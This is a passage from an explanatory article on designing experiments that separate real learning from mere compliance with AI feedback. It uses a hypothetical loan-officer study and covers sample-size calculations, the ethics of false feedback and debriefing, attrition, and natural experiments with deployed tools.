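Selective publication inflates the averages further, because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect to 0.20, about a third of its original size. They estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two in five would be negative, which is close to the share Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback thirty years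 earlier.

### Averaging accurate and inaccurate feedback

Even a meta-analysis of well-run, unaided tests could hide whether people had learned from the feedback or only followed it. The average effect depends on how often the feedback was right:

average effect = share accurate × effect of accurate feedback + share inaccurate × effect of inaccurate feedback

Suppose an AI's assessments are right 75% of the time. One group of people learns from the correct assessments and recognises and ignores the false ones. Another group follows every assessment, so a false one harms their later decisions as much as a true one helps.

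| | Effect when accurate | Effect when inaccurate | Average if 75% are accurate | Average if 50% are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore false assessments | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| People follow every assessment | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both groups improve by 0.30 with the original AI, so a meta-analysis would treat their results as the same. With an AI that is right only half the time, the first group would still benefit, but the second would gain nothing on average, with half of its members getting better and half getting worse.

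Researchers can't recover this difference afterwards unless the original studies recorded whether each piece of feedback was correct. *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025), which draws on 33 research reviews, notes that schools have adopted AI feedback tools faster than anyone has examined the feedback they produce. A teacher who reads that AI feedback raises scores by 0.30 therefore can't tell how it will affect scores in a subject where the AI is often wrong.

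## How to design a study that tells learning from suggestion

To tell learning from suggestion, researchers need to know which of an AI's comments are true, and the surest way is to control this themselves. Hardly any of the experiments described so far did so and also tested people weeks later without the AI. The study below does both, for an AI that comments on loan decisions.

The closest published protocol, in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), is for AI that helps people check claims. Participants first check claims without AI, are then randomly assigned to groups, and are tested on new claims later, for example after 7 to 14 days. The main groups differ in whether and when people see the AI's answer. Trattner adds that studies of whether people detect errors should also vary whether the AI is right.

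### An invented bank with two repayment plans

The participants are trainee loan officers who don't yet handle real applications, so no borrower suffers if a false comment misleads them. They judge applications to an invented bank. Most of its loans are ordinary, but some are on a "Maple" repayment plan and some on a "Cedar" plan. On one of these plans, four in five loans default, compared with half of all other loans. The risky plan is Maple for half of the trainees and Cedar for the rest. The same comment about Maple is therefore true for some trainees and false for others, so its wording can't explain why one group follows it more than the other.

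Every trainee decides 60 loan applications before getting any AI feedback. This baseline measures how well they judge loans and whether they lean toward approving or rejecting them.

A computer then randomly assigns them to four groups, so neither self-selection nor natural recovery from an unusually bad baseline can explain a difference between the groups. Everyone practises on 60 new applications and enters each decision before any comment on it appears, so nobody can copy the AI's verdict.

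- The accurate group reads a comment after approving a loan on the risky plan, such as "Too lenient. You gave too little weight to the Maple plan."
- The inaccurate group reads the same kind of comment after approving a loan on the harmless plan.
- The sham group reads comments about as often, but after randomly chosen decisions and with no mention of a plan. Most of these trainees read that they were too lenient and should look at the application as a whole. The others read that they were too strict.
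- The last group practises without feedback.

The group without feedback shows how much people improve through practice. The sham group believes an AI is assessing its work, so it shows what people gain by trying harder and whether being checked makes them stricter. The group given inaccurate feedback shows how far people follow false comments.

During practice, all trainees can consult a folder of 100 old loans with their outcomes. Without this evidence, even a perfectly rational person would follow true and false comments equally.

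### Testing without the AI

The trainees then lose access to the AI without warning and decide 60 new applications, followed by another 60 four weeks later. Because the applications are new, the trainees can't just repeat verdicts they remember, and the four-week delay gives short-lived influences time to fade.

Taking the first test is practice and could affect results on the second, so only a randomly chosen half of each group takes it. The researchers also rotate the sets of applications, using one set as the baseline for some trainees and as the final test for others. Otherwise, a harder final set would look like a loss of skill.

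The tests need plenty of both good and bad loans. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students practised diagnosis with an AI. Some were told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. In the later unaided test, "positive" was the correct answer to all 30 cases that followed a hidden rule. A student who had learned the rule would have got the same score as one who had only become more likely to say "positive".

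Trainees can skip an application without penalty. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* treats skipped problems as a sign of how willing people are to try, separate from their ability. Trainees should also know that no manager will see their scores, or they may still decide cautiously out of fear of being checked. Similarly, Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, recommends that researchers control students' data, not the teachers who grade them.

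### What each explanation predicts

Each row of the table shows how the final test should differ from the baseline if only one explanation were at work.

| | Accurate feedback | Inaccurate feedback | Sham feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | More rejections on the risky plan | No change | No change | No change |
| Acquired error | No error to acquire | More rejections on the harmless plan | No change | No change |
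| Compliance | More rejections of every kind | More rejections of every kind | More or fewer rejections, as the comments demand | No change |
| Practice | Better judgement of ordinary loans | The same improvement | The same improvement | The same improvement |
| Increased effort | Better judgement of ordinary loans | The same improvement | The same improvement | No change |

Several explanations will usually be true at once. If the patterns in the first two rows are equally strong, the feedback worked as a suggestion, even though the accurate group ended up with a true rule.

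Here is a made-up set of results from the test after four weeks.

| | Ordinary loans judged correctly | Risky-plan loans rejected | Harmless-plan loans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at baseline | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| No feedback | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Sham, "too lenient" | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| Sham, "too strict" | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| Accurate feedback | 70% | 78% | 54% |
| Inaccurate feedback | 70% | 54% | 68% |

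Practice improved people's judgement of ordinary loans by 2 points. Everyone who received comments gained another 3 points, even when the comments were meaningless, so the extra gain came from effort. The two sham groups judged ordinary loans equally well but moved 4 points in opposite directions on the two plans, and this shift came from compliance. Fear of being checked would, by itself, have made both groups stricter.

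Compared with trainees who had read meaningless criticism of their leniency, the accurate group rejected 24 percentage points more of the risky loans, and the inaccurate group rejected 14 points more of the harmless ones. The true rule's effect was therefore 10 points larger, perhaps because some trainees checked the folder, but the false rule still had more than half the effect of the true one. A bank that tested only accurate feedback would have seen the 78% but would not have learned how easily its trainees could be misled.

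### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the 5% level, if the effect is real. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the effect must then be 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, each group therefore needs

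n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

which is about 175 people if d is 0.3.

Showing that one effect is larger than another takes more people, because each effect is a difference between two groups. With four groups the standard error is √(4/n), so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4 and the number of people needed in each group doubles to about 350. Data Colada's *RCode validating 2n rule* (2014) checks this doubling by simulation.

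| People needed in each group | Difference of 0.3 | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One effect, two groups | 174 | 392 | 1,568 |
| Gap between two effects, four groups | 348 | 784 | 3,136 |

In the loan study, the sham trainees who read "too lenient" can serve as the comparison for both true and false comments, because each comparison uses different loans. The study could have 350 people in that group, 350 each in the accurate and inaccurate groups, and 175 each in the other two, for a total of 1,400. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score cuts the number needed by 36%.

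Expecting a gap of 0.3 may be optimistic. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares earlier trials that gave some people access to AI and then tested everyone without it. In one trial, two AI tools had effects of −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations. In another, the effect was 0.34 for unrestricted AI tutoring and 0.13 for restricted tutoring. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 in studies of everyday use, which requires thousands of participants.

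Small studies also produce exaggerated results. A study with 350 people in total can detect an effect of 0.3, but it has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between the effects of two kinds of feedback. According to the same sample-size guide, statistically significant results from such studies would overstate that difference more than threefold on average.

If feedback works only by suggestion, people should follow true and false comments equally, but a non-significant gap between the two is weak evidence that they do. Trattner recommends deciding beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 350 people in each of four groups, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.18 either side of the estimate. If the limit is 0.2, the researchers could conclude that people followed true and false comments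 equally only if the measured gap was within about 0.02 of zero.

### The ethics of false feedback

The American Psychological Association's rules, as summarised in *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021), allow deception only if a study has enough scientific, educational or practical value to justify the deception. Researchers must also explain it to participants as soon as possible. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, US ethics boards can approve incomplete consent if the risk is minimal, people's rights and welfare do not suffer, and the research would be impracticable with full consent. Whenever possible, participants must also receive a full explanation afterwards, known as a debriefing.

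Researchers can reduce the deception by telling all trainees at the start that some of the AI's comments may be wrong. This might make people warier than they would be with an ordinary product, but it lets them decide whether to risk getting wrong comments. Athabasca University's *Principle E* also suggests describing the whole study, including the deception, to people who won't take part. If more than perhaps 5% of them would refuse to join, the researchers should reconsider the study.

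The four-week test conflicts with the duty to explain the deception promptly, because the inaccurate group has to keep its false rule until that test. The invented plans make this easier to justify, since nobody will ever apply for a Maple loan. But a false rule about self-employed applicants could do real harm in those four weeks. Trattner says that researchers shouldn't postpone a necessary correction just to protect their results. If real harm were possible, they would have to correct the rule after the first test and measure only how much of the error remained.

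A routine debriefing may not undo the error. Greenspan and Loftus describe a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people received false scores on an unfamiliar task. The scores still influenced them after they learned the scores were random, but a fuller explanation of how such beliefs persist worked better. In *Debriefed but still troubled?* (Miketta and Friese, 2019), people received false feedback about their intelligence, attractiveness or likeability, and some emotional effects lasted two weeks or longer despite debriefing. The AI's comments should therefore criticise the trainee's loan decisions, not the trainee.

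Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that false claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. After a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had never seen the claims. In later experiments, a new debriefing worked much better. People read a detailed correction right after the researchers measured their beliefs, and had to tick a box confirming that they had seen false information. The experiments didn't test these elements separately. Ticking a box doesn't prove that someone has changed their mind for good, and Clayton and colleagues call for longer studies.

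Debriefing has worked in other studies. Standard debriefings corrected harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, and a rule about an imaginary loan is more like those myths than like a political belief. In *Debriefing works*, belief in invented news stories had fallen a week after a detailed explanation. Greenspan and Loftus eliminated the effect of a false detail about a filmed theft by naming the detail and explaining what was wrong with it.

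The loan study should end in the same way. The researchers tell each trainee which comments were false, show that loans with the harmless plan default no more often than others, and let the trainee decide a few of those loans again. Anyone who still rejects too many gets more help. To look for errors that outlast the study, the researchers could copy *Fool me twice*, which followed up 630 people six months after they had seen invented political news and compared them with 474 new recruits.

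### Uncertain answers, missing people and hidden chatbots

The invented bank has a known default rate for each plan, but in real cases borrowers' records may be incomplete, or medical experts may disagree about a scan. If a tenth of the comments labelled accurate are wrong and a tenth of those labelled inaccurate are right, each group receives some of the feedback meant for the other, and the measured gap shrinks to 80% of its true size. A gap of 0.3 becomes 0.24, and the number of people needed in each of four groups rises from about 350 to 545.

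Researchers could use only cases that experts agree on, but these may be easier than the ones people need help with. Trattner recommends recording the disagreements, which at least lets others check whether the results depend on the disputed cases. For personal choices with no correct answer, researchers can test whether feedback helps people follow rules they accepted beforehand, and include control rules to identify people who accept any rule.

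Some trainees won't come back after four weeks. In a study that Trattner summarises, 474 of 552 people returned after a median of eight days. If 80% return, the loan study has to recruit 1,750 people to end up with 1,400.

Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem if those who leave differ from those who stay. *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, suggests that people who resent a deception may be less likely to answer a follow-up survey. Suppose 438 trainees received inaccurate feedback, 350 returned, and those 350 rejected 68% of the harmless loans. If the 88 missing trainees had never believed the feedback and would have rejected 54%, the whole group's rejection rate would be about 65%, and the acquired error would shrink from 14 points to 11. Researchers should report how many people left each group and recalculate their results under similar assumptions about the missing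 people.

Trainees who take the final test at home may ask another AI for answers, which can badly distort the results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines a college mathematics placement test with word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they have to work on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. So an unsupervised test could make a loss of skill look like a large gain.

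Supervision is the best way to stop participants from consulting a chatbot, but it makes a study of 1,400 people expensive. A cheaper option is to supervise a random sample and compare its scores with everyone else's. Researchers can also present applications in an interactive format that is hard to paste into a chatbot, but this helps less against AI systems that can read a screen.

### Studying products that people already use

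A company can't ethically give its customers false feedback to study its effects, but it can study the mistakes its AI makes anyway. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Hotline workers decided which of 11,802 reports to investigate. They investigated 66% of the cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The workers could also see the family's records and knew what the caller had said, which may be how they noticed that something was wrong.

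Researchers who use natural errors can't control where they occur. The fault affected cases where the tool had miscounted parts of a family's history, and those cases may have differed from others in ways that influenced the workers directly. The workers also saw the scores before deciding, so the study shows how people treat advice, not what they learn from feedback. A company that finds a similar fault in a feedback tool could tell users about the mistake, then compare the later decisions of those who got wrong feedback with the later decisions of those who got correct feedback.

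Randomly delaying feedback restores the missing comparison group. The company switches the tool on for a random half of its users now and for the rest two months later. In the meantime, the AI also assesses the waiting users' decisions, but the company stores these comments without showing them. Once the correct answers are known, researchers can compare users who saw a mistaken comment with users who would have seen one, and do the same for accurate comments, without having to invent false ones. The design has no sham group, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of the extra effort it inspires. The AI's mistakes will also cluster in difficult cases, so people may respond differently to accurate and mistaken comments because the cases differ. The comparison ends after two months, when everyone has the tool.

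If everyone already has access, the company can encourage a random half to use the feature, perhaps with a message on the screen. Suppose 30% of the encouraged users try it, compared with 10% of the others, and the encouraged half later makes 1 percentage point more correct decisions. If the message affects decisions only by getting people to use the feature, the average benefit to those it persuaded is

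1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 percentage points

This would be a much better instrument than the one in the chess study, where players chose when to try the analysis. However, it can't be used to estimate the effect on people who would always or never use the feature, and the message might make users more careful even if they ignore the feature. The study would also need about 4,400 people per group instead of 175, because the message changes the behaviour of only a fifth of the users who receive it. The average difference between the groups would therefore be a fifth of the true effect, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people.

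Outages provide an unaided test that users can't prepare for, as they did in the call centre, but researchers can't control the timing or the cases. If a system fails when it is busiest, people may face unusual work that day, and they may open another chatbot while they wait. Most outages are also too short to show whether a skill lasts for weeks. A company could run a better test by asking for volunteers and switching off their feedback for randomly chosen weeks. The volunteers would still remember the most recent comments in the first few days, but less so by the end.
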